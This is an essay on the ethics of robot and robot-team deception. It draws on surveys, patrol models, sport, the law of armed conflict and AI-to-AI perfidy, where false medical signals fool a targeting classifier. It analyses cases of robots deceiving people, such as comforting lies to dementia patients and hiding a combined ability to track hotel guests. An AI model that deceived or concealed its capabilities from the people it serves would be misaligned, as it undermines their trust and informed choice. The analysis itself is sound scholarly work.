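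For *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) surveyed 825 American adults, with an average age of 64, in June 2020. They asked respondents to imagine having dementia, and to say how comfortable they would be if the person who supported them let them believe that an artificial companion was human. About 69 per cent were uncomfortable, including 44 per cent who were very uncomfortable. Only 9 per cent were very comfortable. Respondents aged 65 or over, who were closer to the situation, disliked the idea more than younger ones did. The expected benefit was also in doubt, since 69 per cent thought that such a companion probably or definitely wouldn't make them less lonely.

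Defenders of other-oriented deception can reply that paternalism is objectionable only when it overrides someone's judgement, and a person panicking in a smoke-filled corridor cannot judge which exit to take. A falsehood that calms them may restore their ability to decide, and the rescuers can admit the lie afterwards and hear any complaint. Nearly everyone would presumably be glad of the deception if it saved their life.

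This reply is much weaker for dementia, because the patient may never again be able to approve or complain. The best remaining guide is what the person wanted before they became ill, and Berridge and colleagues give some reason to think that many would have refused. Their evidence is limited, because almost all the respondents were white, they had volunteered for research on technology and health, and mistaking a machine for a person is different from hearing a comforting lie about a dead husband. People may also be poor judges of what they will want once they are ill. Instead of guessing from a survey, a care home can ask each resident early in the illness and record the answer.

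Kind deceptions are harder to contain when a team carries them out. If three robots in a burning building stroll towards the exit as if nothing were urgent, so that one panicking man will follow them calmly, other people on the same floor who see them may conclude that they have time to collect their belongings. A rescuer who whispers a reassuring lie to one person does not run this risk.

The robots in a team also have to give consistent answers. If a woman in a care home asks one robot when her late husband will be back and it answers "soon", the robot that brings the laundry must not tell her that he is dead. Every robot she might ask has to go along with the lie, so if she is lucid one day and wants the truth, she will have to get it from a person.

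### Deceptions that may not be weighed

People who believe in a right not to be deceived can reject weighing benefits against harms altogether. A hospital may not secretly remove one patient's kidney to save another, even if the other patient needs it far more. The first patient's right rules the operation out, rather than counting as one more harm to weigh. On this view, some deceptions are wrong in the same way, even if they would do more good than harm.

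The families at the border are doing nothing wrong, and their lives may depend on judging the risk correctly, so they have a strong claim not to be misled about it. The thieves presumably have no such claim. A defender of rights can therefore condemn the patrol at the border and permit the one that deceives thieves, without counting thefts or crossings.

An absolute right not to be deceived would forbid a rescue robot from falsely telling a panicking man that the stairs are clear of smoke, even if he would otherwise jump from a window. Few people accept that. But the consequentialist test implies that any net gain justifies deception, which would allow a team to mislead someone for a trivial overall benefit.

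Threshold views treat the right as a limit that can be overridden only when enough is at stake. In the earlier notation, let *G* = *V*(*d*) − *V*(*h*) be how much better the deception would be than the best honest alternative. A consequentialist permits the deception when *G* is greater than 0, while someone who thinks the right is absolute forbids it however large *G* is. On a threshold view, *G* must exceed some amount *t*, which may be higher for more serious deceptions. If *t* is roughly the value of saving a life, the rescue robot may lie about the stairs, but a courier company may not stage a fake diversion to save its customers an hour.

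Critics ask where *t* comes from, and why a tiny difference in the stakes should turn a forbidden deception into a permitted one. Defenders can answer that many sensible distinctions have no sharp boundary. For example, a child doesn't become old enough to stay home alone at an exact moment, but a parent can still leave a child alone too early.

A harder problem is whether small benefits can add up to reach the threshold. Suppose a city's delivery robots stage a fake traffic jam every morning, which misleads a few hundred drivers and saves 100,000 others a minute each. That comes to nearly 1,700 hours a day. If minutes add up without limit, the city can meet any threshold by deceiving people on a large enough scale. Some supporters of threshold views therefore count only benefits comparable in seriousness to the right in question, so that no number of saved minutes could outweigh it. The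 problem is pressing for robot teams because repeating a trick costs almost nothing once the robots are on the road.

Consequentialists can support something close to a right not to be deceived, because a firm rule with a few narrow exceptions may produce better results than letting each operator do the calculation. Operators see their own gains clearly but hardly see the losses of those deceived, so their calculations will tend to favour deception. Unlike someone who believes in the right itself, though, a consequentialist would give up the rule if it did more harm than good.

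### Costs that build up over time

A deception that passes the test once may fail it when repeated, partly because the people deceived learn from it. In experiments by Dragan and colleagues, reviewed by Esposito and colleagues, robots concealed which of two targets they were heading for. An exaggerated feint towards the wrong target fooled people best at first, but they adapted to it over several rounds. Mixing deceptive moves with truthful ones kept people uncertain for longer, but it meant that the robots' honest movements stopped being informative too.

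People also tend to trust a deceptive robot less, even when little is at stake. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) describes a trial in which 60 participants aged 18 to 25 spent 20 rounds predicting where a simulated robot was going. Half faced a program that adapted its tricks to them, and half faced tricks chosen at random. According to Esposito and colleagues, deceptive movement made the robot seem more intelligent and entertaining but much less trustworthy.

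*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* shows the same trade-off in a nearly harmless deception. A robot arm held out a toy ice cream cone, pulled it away in a series of five tricks, and always handed it over in the end. The 90 participants with usable data enjoyed this more than a plain handover, but they trusted the robot less and felt less safe.

Deception does not always cause these losses. In one game that Esposito and colleagues describe, a robot secretly adjusted who won to even out the wins among the players. The 24 students were no less willing to play again after learning about this. But when a robot in a driving simulation lied about the police, people trusted it less once they found out, whether or not it apologised.

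Some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the deception. In the earlier example, suppose word gets out that half the robots at the medicine store are dummies, and thieves begin to suspect the same of every patrol. A nearby pharmacy has eight working robots. Two thieves a year used to try to rob it, and 0.8 succeeded. Now six try and 2.4 succeed, which is 1.6 more thefts a year. Two such pharmacies together lose more than the store gained. The thieves also do badly, because they wrongly suspect the pharmacy of using dummies and its patrol catches 3.6 of them a year instead of 1.2.

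Rivals may also copy a successful trick. For example, ten courier firms might each be able to gain £5,000 a month by staging fake crowds, but each firm that does so costs each of the ten firms £1,000 in lost public trust. Whatever the others do, a firm is £4,000 better off if it joins in. But if all ten do it, each gains £5,000 and loses £10,000. If each firm considers only whether its own deception is profitable, they can therefore all end up worse off, even without counting the harm to drivers.

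### The price of deception

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a way to measure whether deception leaves a group of robots better or worse off overall. In their model each robot has a private fact, such as its destination or how well it can manoeuvre, and tries to keep its own costs low. The price of deception is

*p* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + *w*₀) / (Σ *w*ᵢ*D*ᵢ + *w*₀)

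where *K*ᵢ is robot *i*'s expected total cost if everyone knows all the private facts, *D*ᵢ is its total cost when the facts stay private, and *wᵢ* is the weight that the designer gives to that robot. The weights add up to 1, and *w*₀ is a separate positive constant. Despite the name, a high price is good news: if *p* is above 1, the robots' combined cost is lower with deception than without it.

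Huang and Zhu test this on two simulated drones, an evader and a pursuer. The evader is heading for one of two harbours, and the pursuer tries to be close to the evader after 40 time steps so that it can interfere with the evader's signals. The target harbour is hidden from the pursuer, and the evader exploits this by first flying towards a point midway between the two harbours.

The pursuer revises its belief after every move using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on each harbour by how much more likely the move is if that harbour is the target. Suppose the pursuer first gives the true harbour a probability of 0.1, and each move is twice as likely if that harbour is the target. After four moves the probability is 0.64, and after seven it is 0.93. While the evader flies towards the midpoint, its moves fit both harbours about equally well, so the pursuer learns little.

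In the simulations, a pursuer that learned in this way ended up near the evader even if its first guess was badly wrong. One that waited until it was sure before moving did far worse, and its results worsened steeply the longer it took to find out. A mark can therefore lose by refusing to act on anything doubtful, as well as by being deceived.

The pursuer can also bluff about its abilities. Pretending to be nimble could help a pursuer that manoeuvred poorly, but a nimble pursuer gained nothing by pretending to be clumsy. When the two drones were weighted equally, the price of deception could rise above 1, which means that deception sometimes lowered their combined cost.

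The price depends heavily on the weights, which are a moral choice rather than a measurement. Suppose the deceiver and the mark would each have a cost of 50 if everything were known, and deception cuts the deceiver's cost to 20 but raises the mark's to 60, leaving the mark worse off whatever the weights. Ignoring the constant, equal weights give a price of 50/40, or 1.25, which looks like an improvement. If the mark's cost has a weight of 0.9, the price is 50/56, or about 0.89, and the same deception looks harmful.

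The measure also omits things that the consequentialist test counts. It covers only the robots in the game, so it ignores bystanders and lost trust unless the designer adds them to a robot's costs. In the drone example, costs reflect distance and effort, not injury. It also compares deception with a world in which everyone knows everything, although the best honest alternative might be to negotiate, or to keep quiet about one's destination without faking a route.

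### Which deceptions people accept

Surveys can show which considerations people treat as relevant to a deception, though not whether the deception is right. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey about two people frustrated by their mistakes: an older adult sorting pills and a child playing the board game Connect Four. The deception would keep the adult engaged in the task or let the child win.

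A hundred members of the public gave their own opinions. Twenty-two ethics experts answered according to several ethical theories, and could say they were uncertain. When the adult and the child had each made only one mistake, the public's answers did not differ significantly between the two situations. When the adult had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row, the public was significantly less willing to accept deception in the pill task than in the game. The experts' answers showed the same pattern under utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, but not under social justice theory.

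Utilitarians would be expected to consider risk, but risk also affected the Kantian answers. This is more surprising, because an absolute ban on deception would forbid it with pills and board games alike. The experts may have thought that letting a child win hardly counts as deception, or they may have read Kant less strictly than Arkin does. The results are only suggestive, because they come from so few experts and exclude the uncertain answers.

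Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three short stories. In one, a robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years earlier. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot in a shop complains that it will be sore after lifting a couch, though it cannot feel anything. Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100.

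| Story | Mean approval | Mean deceptiveness | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting lie to Maria | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

People found the comforting lie and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, yet their approval of the two differed by 62 points, so perceived deceptiveness alone does not explain their judgements. When Rosero and colleagues asked how participants would justify the robot's behaviour, 58 per cent of those who read about Maria cited sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Only 24 per cent gave a common justification for the filming, usually that it was for security or to check the robot's work. Participants seem to have weighed the purpose against the harm, but the stories also differ in setting, in who is deceived and in what the robot does, so the purpose may not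 explain the whole gap. Opinions of the lie to Maria also varied widely, and many people disapproved of it even though the average was +22.7.

The approval of the lie to Maria contrasts with the discomfort in Berridge and colleagues' survey. The deceptions were different, but Rosero's participants were also judging a lie told to somebody else, while Berridge's imagined having dementia themselves. People may be more willing to accept a kind deception when they aren't its target.

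People's judgments of robot deception also seem to depend on how general the question is. In Shim and Arkin's experiment, participants struggled to judge broad statements, such as whether a robot should always be honest. They accepted deception slightly more when they were asked about a specific setting, such as medicine or search and rescue, and told that the deception would be used strictly to benefit people.

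None of these surveys tested a team of robots. Rosero and colleagues found that people are more likely to blame someone besides the robot when its deception seems to serve someone else. Of the 161 people who read about the filming, 111 also blamed the owner or manager of the property, whereas most readers of the other two stories blamed only the robot. People might assign blame differently again for a team, because its members can share the work of deceiving. Researchers could test this by telling Maria's story in two versions, one with a single robot and one in which three robots all assure her that her husband is on his way.

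## Deception in sport and war

A footballer who looks left and passes right has deceived an opponent, yet hardly anyone thinks this needs an excuse. The usual explanation is that both players agreed to a game in which such things happen. Armies have long defended camouflage and decoys in a similar way. Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. The contestants have accepted rules that allow certain deceptions.
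2. The rules allow every side the same deceptions.
3. The effects of the deceptions stay inside the contest.
4. A contestant who deceives an opponent on these terms therefore does not wrong them.

Agreeing to the rules of a game in advance answers the Kantian objection that nobody can consent to being deceived. A poker player can't consent to a particular bluff but can agree beforehand to a game that includes bluffing. If the argument works, there is also no need to weigh the gains and harms of each bluff, because the players have already given up any complaint about being bluffed.

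### Robot football

In a football match between teams of five robots, one attacker might sprint to the left as though to receive a pass. Two defenders follow it, and another attacker takes the ball through the gap they leave.

The defending robots cannot accept being deceived, but the people who built and entered them have accepted it, and they are the only ones on that side who could complain. Their acceptance is clear for feints, which everyone expects, and less clear for tricks that the rules don't mention. Suppose a team paints its robots with a pattern that the opponents' cameras detect as the ball. Entrants who agreed to the rules have not obviously agreed to this. The league can settle the matter with a new rule before next season.

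Allowing every team to feint does not make them all equally good at it. A university team with fast robots will feint better than a school team with slow ones, but it will also shoot better, and nobody calls that cheating. It would be unfair, however, if the organisers secretly gave one team the other's vision software. Both teams would still be allowed to feint, but only one would know exactly what the other's robots could be made to see.

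The effects of deception in robot sport are hard to confine to the contest. Suppose the referee can send a radio signal that stops every robot so that someone can safely remove a broken one from the pitch. A team that faked the signal could freeze its opponents and score. Other teams would then program their robots not to obey the signal automatically, and the next person to walk onto the pitch might get hurt. A sensible league would forbid this trick even if every team wanted to allow it, because referees and handlers depend on the signal too.

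### What people at war have accepted

Military rules have long accepted deception. The Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its army in 1863, called deception in war "a just and necessary means of hostility" (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015, *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*). The same passage allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy.

The comparison with sport is limited, however, because not everyone affected by a war agreed to take part. A volunteer soldier may have accepted the risk of an ambush, but a conscript had no choice, and neither did the people whose town becomes a battlefield. Governments accept treaties on behalf of their citizens, but not all accept the same ones. The United States and Israel, for example, have not joined the 1977 treaty that defines lawful deception.

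Another defense of military deception does not rely on acceptance. It holds that an enemy who may shoot a soldier may surely mislead him. Being misled is usually better than being shot, and deception can also save lives on the deceiver's side. But this argument is too broad, because it would also permit an army to fake a surrender and then open fire.

The argument also assumes that shooting the soldier is justified. The law of war gives an invader and a defender the same permissions, much as a league does for its teams. But someone defending a town against an unprovoked invasion has arguably done nothing to make it right to shoot or deceive them. Equal rules can help limit a war without making the invader's deceptions morally acceptable.

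### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to trust that the law of armed conflict protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. Standard examples are faking surrender, a disabling wound or civilian status.

The article permits ruses, which mislead an enemy or induce him to act recklessly. A ruse must break no rule of the law of armed conflict and must not invite the enemy to trust in protection under that law. The article lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

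In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a ruse he took part in near Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025. His unit did not know who held a certain trench, but knew Russian forces were listening to its radio. Maurin radioed the command centre for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, along with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner.

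The call was a bogus disclosure, like the criminals' staged telephone conversation, and the Russians' reaction revealed who held the trench. The call was not perfidious, because it gave the Russians no reason to think the law protected anybody there. It would have been perfidy if Maurin had said the men in the trench wanted to give up, and his unit had then shot the soldiers who came to accept their surrender.

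Article 37 bans perfidy only if it causes death, injury or capture. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020), Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives the example of a force that sends some of its soldiers out under a flag of truce solely to delay the enemy. If no one is killed, injured or captured as a result, the trick does not violate Article 37, but it is still illegal because a separate and absolute rule forbids misuse of the flag of truce and of emblems such as the red cross. Henderson and colleagues add that Article 37 does not cover perfidy that only destroys property, such as a building or a car.

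Article 37 would not forbid a robot team from faking a surrender to destroy an enemy patrol made up entirely of robots, because the trick would not kill, injure or capture any person. The rule on emblems would still apply if the team showed a white flag.

According to Price, the ban on perfidy serves two purposes. It keeps some communication between enemies reliable, so that they can end a war without one side annihilating the other. It also assures soldiers that an enemy may not lawfully harm them by exploiting their respect for civilians and other protected people.

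A few fake surrenders could endanger many soldiers who genuinely want to surrender. Suppose soldiers accept a surrender as long as they think the chance of a trap is below 5 per cent. In one month, 100 enemy soldiers genuinely try to surrender and four fake it. About 3.8 per cent of the surrenders are false, so the soldiers keep accepting them. With six fakes, the figure is 5.7 per cent, and the soldiers start shooting at everyone who raises a white flag, including the 100 who are genuine. They would be breaking the law, and real soldiers would not all react alike.

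Permission to shoot an enemy soldier doesn't include permission to fake a surrender first. The soldier may die either way, but the fake surrender also endangers people who had no part in it, as the fake stop signal did in the football league.

### Robots in disguise

A robot can look like almost anything, which makes a ruse harder to distinguish from perfidy. Henderson and colleagues consider drones that look like birds and underwater vehicles that look like fish, such as the US Navy's GhostSwimmer, which is about five feet long and swims by moving its tail. The law of armed conflict gives animals no special protection, so a machine disguised as one does not invite trust in such protection. Henderson and colleagues consider the fish closer to camouflage than to perfidy, because its operators only take advantage of the enemy's failure to notice a threat.

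Military aircraft must carry marks that show their nationality and military character, and Henderson and colleagues think this applies to uncrewed aircraft too. But nobody could read the marks in flight on a robot like the DelFly Micro, which weighs three grams and has a ten-centimetre wingspan. Henderson and colleagues consider the rules for small drones unsettled.

Land vehicles do not have to carry marks, but they must not carry false ones. Henderson and colleagues think ground robots with a broadly human shape should be an exception and wear a uniform or another distinctive sign. If such robots looked like civilians, soldiers might start to treat civilians as possible robots.

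These rules create problems for shills, which rely on looking like their targets. To pass for an enemy robot on a battlefield, a shill might have to carry the enemy's markings. Additional Protocol I forbids using those markings during attacks or to shield or assist military operations. A warship, by contrast, may fly a false flag until just before it opens fire. If the enemy's ground robots carry no markings, copying their shape and movements may be lawful.

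A shill that poses as a civilian is worse. Suppose an army plants human-shaped robots in a market and makes them run, so that enemy soldiers follow them into a trap and are captured. The army has faked civilian status to capture an adversary, which Article 37 seems to forbid. Soldiers who remember the trick may then be a danger to real civilians who run through a market.

### The medical convoy

In all these cases, a person could be deceived. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a case in which only machines are deceived.

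A surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move as an evacuation convoy would, and have digital signatures that match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and does not attack. Minutes later, the vehicles, which are uncrewed, release loitering munitions, armed drones that can circle while they look for a target. The drones kill and injure the unprepared defenders. The convoy's only purpose is to carry the munitions as far as possible into contested territory before releasing them.

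White and colleagues call this "AI-to-AI perfidy" and define it narrowly. One system must simulate a sign of protected status in a way that exploits how the enemy's system recognises such signs. The enemy's system must respond as the law requires, for example by holding fire, and the attacker must exploit that response to harm people. The definition covers only deliberate bad faith by the people who design or operate the attacking system, and excludes unforeseen tricks that a machine learns.

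They accept that a classifier neither believes nor trusts anything, but they argue that it relies on a signal in the relevant sense if the signal leads it to act as the duty to protect requires. It does so, for example, when it classes a vehicle as protected and therefore suppresses an attack that would otherwise have been lawful. They argue that the law should treat a machine that stands in for human decisions as an extension of those decisions.

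Price had argued the opposite six years earlier, starting from the wording of Article 37. Price reads "adversary" as a party to the conflict or its people, not their equipment. Confidence means trust, which Price considers uniquely human, and the article refers to leading the adversary "to believe" something. The elements of the crime under the Rome Statute and the US rule for military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

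Price's main example comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which an international group of experts examined how the law applies to cyber operations. In the example, an enemy sends malicious software to officials' pacemakers, disguised as an update from the manufacturer. The pacemakers install it, malfunction and kill some of the officials. Most of the experts thought this would be perfidy. A minority thought it would not, because confidence requires a human being, and Price agrees with the minority.

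Price acknowledges that this leads to an odd result. The attack would be perfidious if the officials had to approve the update on their phones, because it would deceive them, but not if the pacemakers installed it automatically, even though the same people would die in the same way. Price replies that the ban exists to preserve trust between people, and that killing a combatant without deceiving anyone does not damage that trust.

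This reply is weaker for the medical convoy. Price points out that a pacemaker accepts software because certain conditions are met, not because the software has protected status. The surveillance system in the convoy case also checks conditions, but its designers gave it a category for medical vehicles so that it would spare them. Once its operators learn of the trick, they have reason to distrust the next convoy, which may be carrying patients. The deception therefore damages the protection the ban is meant to preserve, even if no person was watching the screen.

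White and colleagues explain the purpose of the ban better than Price does, but Price's reading is closer to the ban's wording. The wording matters especially when a court is deciding whether to convict someone, because people are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids.

Price would deal with deceived machines by extending a different rule, the ban on misusing emblems, to cover images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. His example is stickers on soldiers' clothing that look meaningless to people but that an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross. Extending the ban would have one advantage over the approach of White and colleagues, since misusing an emblem is illegal even if nobody gets hurt.

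An extended rule on emblems might not cover robots that imitate civilians, because civilians do not wear an emblem. For example, a team of uncrewed cars could imitate the slow, uneven traffic of families leaving a city so that an enemy's system lets it through. Price writes that the ban on perfidy exists partly to cover protection that does not depend on an emblem, but on his reading the ban would not apply to these cars either, as long as they fooled only machines.

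The functional view also has difficulties. White and colleagues discuss signals that look like random noise to people but that a classifier has learned to associate with medical convoys. They would count using such a signal as perfidy if the attacker designed it to trigger that association and exploited the result. Price worries that a broad rule would also outlaw ordinary camouflage, at least in computer networks, where nearly everything is civilian and hidden software has to resemble what surrounds it.

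One way to separate the two is to ask whether the trick would still work if the enemy's system had no category for protected people or vehicles. A robot under a grey sheet would still get past, because the system fails to detect it. The false convoy would not, because it relies on the system classing it as something it must not attack. The test is less useful for a system that labels everything either "military" or "civilian", because such a system labels as civilian anything it fails to recognise as military.

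### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues argue that if the law allowed tricks like the false convoy, it would create a "compliance paradox". The more reliably an army's systems respected protected signals, the more easily an unscrupulous enemy could exploit those systems. Armies would then have an incentive to build systems that respect the signals less.

Suppose that fifty genuine medical convoys and two false ones use a road in a year. A system that spares every convoy with a medical signal lets both false ones through. If its operators set it to attack half of them at random, on average it will stop one false convoy and hit twenty-five genuine ones. A commander who counted only casualties on their own side might accept this terrible trade.

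Machines feel no pity for someone who pretends to be wounded, but White and colleagues argue that they can still be fooled in this way because they follow rules consistently, which lets an enemy probe a system until its responses are predictable. Machines also make the trick easier to repeat. An army has to find people willing to fake a surrender, but it can copy a successful false signal to a whole fleet of robots.

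Banning the trick removes the enemy's legal excuse, but it does not protect an army from an enemy who breaks the law. A violation can also be difficult to prove, since a government can claim that its system learned the trick by accident.

Price's general answer is that armies should guard their own systems. The law lets a force use its enemy's passwords because armies are responsible for protecting and changing their own. But Price explains that flags and emblems can't work if they are secret or constantly changing. The same is true of a medical signal, which every side must be able to recognise. An army could check suspicious convoys more closely, for example by sending a drone to look inside, but a wounded person in a real ambulance would have to wait.

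The ease of fooling machines is also an argument against deploying autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. A weapon that acts at once may fire before anyone notices the mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. No one was trying to deceive the system, but the incident shows that human doubt can catch a machine's error.

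Attempts to fix such weaknesses can put civilians at greater risk. If an army disguises its tanks so that they look like buses to heat sensors, the enemy may adjust its weapons to attack anything with the heat signature of a bus.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that people are easy to fool too. A human officer who saw the right codes, the right movements and a match in the register would probably have spared the false convoy as well. A robot can also wait for the other side to shoot first, if waiting puts nobody's life at risk. The argument from deception is therefore stronger against weapons that could be tricked into firing on the wrong people than against those that could only be tricked into holding fire. It supports human checks on attacks more clearly than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

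### What the US Army wants from its robots

In *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive Its Enemies*, Trevithick (2026) reported in October that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued the same month, helps explain the interest. It states that constant observation makes concealment and surprise "increasingly difficult", and that robots, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence must reach units "at scale". An army that can't hide its vehicles may still be able to confuse an enemy about which ones matter.

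*Why the Army Needs Deception Groups*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the US Army to revive its "ghost armies", units whose job is deception. During the Second World War, one such unit used inflatable tanks and recorded sounds to impersonate much larger forces.

A convincing decoy can take equipment away from the unit that uses it. *Like Moths to a False Flame*, an article on the U.S. Army's website, explains that a false command post must give off the same kinds of signals as a real one, so a unit has to give up some of its own radios and command equipment to run it. The article describes decoys meant to mislead human analysts. Maurin thinks armies should now also aim to mislead the automated systems that detect and classify targets. He presents this as a proposal, not something he has seen work, and he has a commercial interest because he founded a company that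 develops decoys.

Groups of drones already carry out ruses in Ukraine. According to Maurin, Russia has flown unarmed decoys alongside armed drones since 2024, using lenses that make the decoys look enough like armed drones on radar for defenders to treat them as a threat. Like Maurin's radio call, the decoys mislead the enemy about a military force without involving a false claim to legal protection.

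Breaking Defense's *Army Explores Robot Decoys & Cannon-Fired Jamming Pods* opens with an imagined operation in which robots act as decoys for tanks. A column of American tanks reaches a fork in the road and turns left. Each tank drops off a small robot, and the robots turn right. The tanks switch off their long-range radios while the robots transmit strong signals, and the enemy's rockets destroy the robots instead of the tanks.

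This is close to an ideal ruse because the deception fits the examples in Article 37, both sides may use it, and the rockets hit machines that the army was willing to lose.

### When a ruse draws fire towards civilians

Now suppose there is a village on the right-hand road. The rockets would have killed ten soldiers in the tanks, but the decoys draw the rockets to the village, where they kill three people.

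The decoys are still not perfidious, but a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule. Price cites a duty to separate military forces and activities from civilians as far as feasible. An operator who sent the robots through the village when an empty road was available would probably have violated that duty, but the village route might well be lawful if the only other road ran past a hospital.

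That would not by itself make the ruse acceptable. Counting deaths alone favours it, since three is fewer than ten. But the argument from accepted rules does not support it, because the soldiers have moved a danger from themselves to villagers who were not fighting, had not accepted any rules, and have no matching permission to send rockets towards the soldiers.

British intelligence faced a similar choice in 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London. Its double agents misreported where the bombs were landing so that the Germans would shorten their aim and more bombs would fall south-east of the centre, where fewer people lived. The minister Herbert Morrison objected to choosing which Londoners would be hit. That deception at least moved the danger from some civilians to fewer others, whereas the robots at the fork would move it from soldiers to civilians.

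The enemy fired the rockets and shares responsibility with the army for where they landed, especially if it saw the village and fired anyway. But the army's plan depended on the enemy firing at the robots, so the army can't treat the attack as a surprise. The army chose where the rockets would fall, even if it did not want anyone there to die.

Operators of decoy robots have fewer excuses than soldiers would have for endangering civilians. A tank column may have to pass through a village to reach its objective, but a decoy only has to attract attention. Its operators can send it across an empty field, or turn it away from houses once the shooting starts. If the only convincing route runs through the village, they can give up the ruse and look for another way to protect the tanks.

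The ethical judgement can also depend on what the operators know. Maurin's radio call apparently brought a prisoner into the open, where someone might have shot at him. Maurin could not have known that the Russians were holding a prisoner there, so blaming him for that risk would be unfair. A unit that had seen the prisoner on the drone's camera before making a second call would have had to take him into account.

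## Teams whose robots differ in what they can do

The decoys at the fork could draw rockets but, unlike the tanks they imitated, could not fight. Such a mixed team may raise moral questions that a team of identical robots would not. Robotics research contains hardly any argument about whether it does, and the best-documented real case comes from the war in Ukraine.

### Two kinds of difference

Robots in a team can differ in capability, meaning their sensors, weapons or speed. They can also differ in role or knowledge, which depends on their instructions. A scarecrow circles the fence as its neighbours do but has no sensors, a difference in capability that new software could not remove. The leader and the shill outside the stadium differ in role and knowledge. They could be the same model, and an operator could make them change places by swapping their software.

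Arkin's remark that shills make a team heterogeneous refers to differences in role. Most of the group tricks in the same abstract, such as feints and false displays, need a division of labour but not different machines. The clearest exception is the scarecrow patrol, which Arkin calls "a form of heterogeneous teaming". Nothing in the shill experiments depends on a difference between the machines, so the experiments cannot fill the gap he noticed in research on robots with differing capabilities.

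### Feigned and hidden capacities

Danaher distinguishes two ways a robot can deceive people about itself. It can signal a capacity it lacks, or use a signal to conceal a capacity it has. A robot can do either without the other. For example, a blind robot that appears to look at people may conceal no capacity, while a robot that looks away as its hidden camera records may have working eyes, so its eyes don't signal a capacity it lacks.

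Danaher thinks that feigning a capacity is usually not deception. Under his ethical behaviourism, complete and consistent behaviour is good evidence of a capacity, just as it is of feelings. Painted eyes are not enough to show that a robot can see, but someone could check whether its gaze follows them round the room or whether it can describe their clothes.

A scarecrow would fail such a check, because anyone could walk past it without setting off an alarm. But a thief can't try this without risking capture, so has to judge by appearances. Danaher's reason for excusing feigned capacities therefore does not excuse scarecrows.

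Danaher writes about single robots, but a team's abilities may differ from what its members appear to do. In window deception, every robot has the sensors it seems to have, but the team pretends to have a strength it lacks.

In *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, Talmor and Agmon show that a steady patrol can place up to ⌊*t*/*d*⌋ − 1 scarecrows between two working robots and still catch every intruder, where *t* is the time a break-in takes, *d* is the distance between neighbouring robots, and the brackets mean rounding down. If eight robots are 15 segments apart and breaking in takes 30 units of time, every other robot can be a scarecrow. An intruder who thinks all eight robots work is mistaken about four of them, but is still correct to expect certain capture.

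A team can also hide an ability that its members have only in combination. Suppose a hotel has one robot that greets guests by name, another that carries their luggage and a third that cleans the rooms. Each robot's abilities are obvious, but together their records show who slept in whose room. The hotel conceals this by giving the robots different brands and voices, so that guests take them for separate systems and would find nothing wrong even if they examined each robot carefully.

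Even Danaher's check can mislead when robots work together. A working robot could signal the scarecrow beside it to stop whenever someone stepped in front of the scarecrow, which would then appear to detect people itself. The two robots can detect people together, but the scarecrow can't do so once the working robot has moved away.

Feigned and hidden capacities also lead to different mistakes. People who believe in a feigned weapon waste effort guarding against it, but overlooking a hidden one can get people hurt and make them wary of robots that really are harmless.

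### The replacement test

We can test whether the robots' different abilities matter morally by imagining a team of identical robots that produces the same false belief in the same people for the same purpose. If the moral judgment stays the same, the differences were only a means of deceiving.

The patrol at the medicine store had four working robots and four scarecrows, and thieves believed all eight were working robots. A team of identical robots can also exaggerate its strength. By Talmor and Agmon's formula for random patrols, five working robots on a boundary of 120 segments can look like eight to thieves who see only 30 segments, since (2 × 120 × 5) / (90 + 60) = 8.

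The match isn't exact, however. Window deception packs working robots into the stretch that the thieves can see, so the guard there is as strong as it looks, whereas scarecrows make thieves overestimate the risk where they plan to enter. A closer replacement would be eight identical robots, each saving power by switching its sensors on at random for half the time. A thief who thinks the chance of capture is 0.6 would again face a true chance of 0.3.

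Whether the deception is acceptable depends on whom the patrol deceives and why, and replacing the scarecrows with robots that have part-time sensors changes neither. If the scarecrows are acceptable at the medicine store, so are these robots. At the border, either patrol would frighten families into staying where they are threatened with massacre.

The test has a limit, since four identical robots moving at a constant speed could not pass for eight by window deception. On the same boundary, a steady patrol of four could do it only if the robots at least tripled their speed when out of sight. Scarecrows need no extra speed, so combining different kinds of robots may make a deception possible, or easy enough to be worth trying. That could lead to more deception, but it would not make any particular deception worse.

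### Decoys among armed drones

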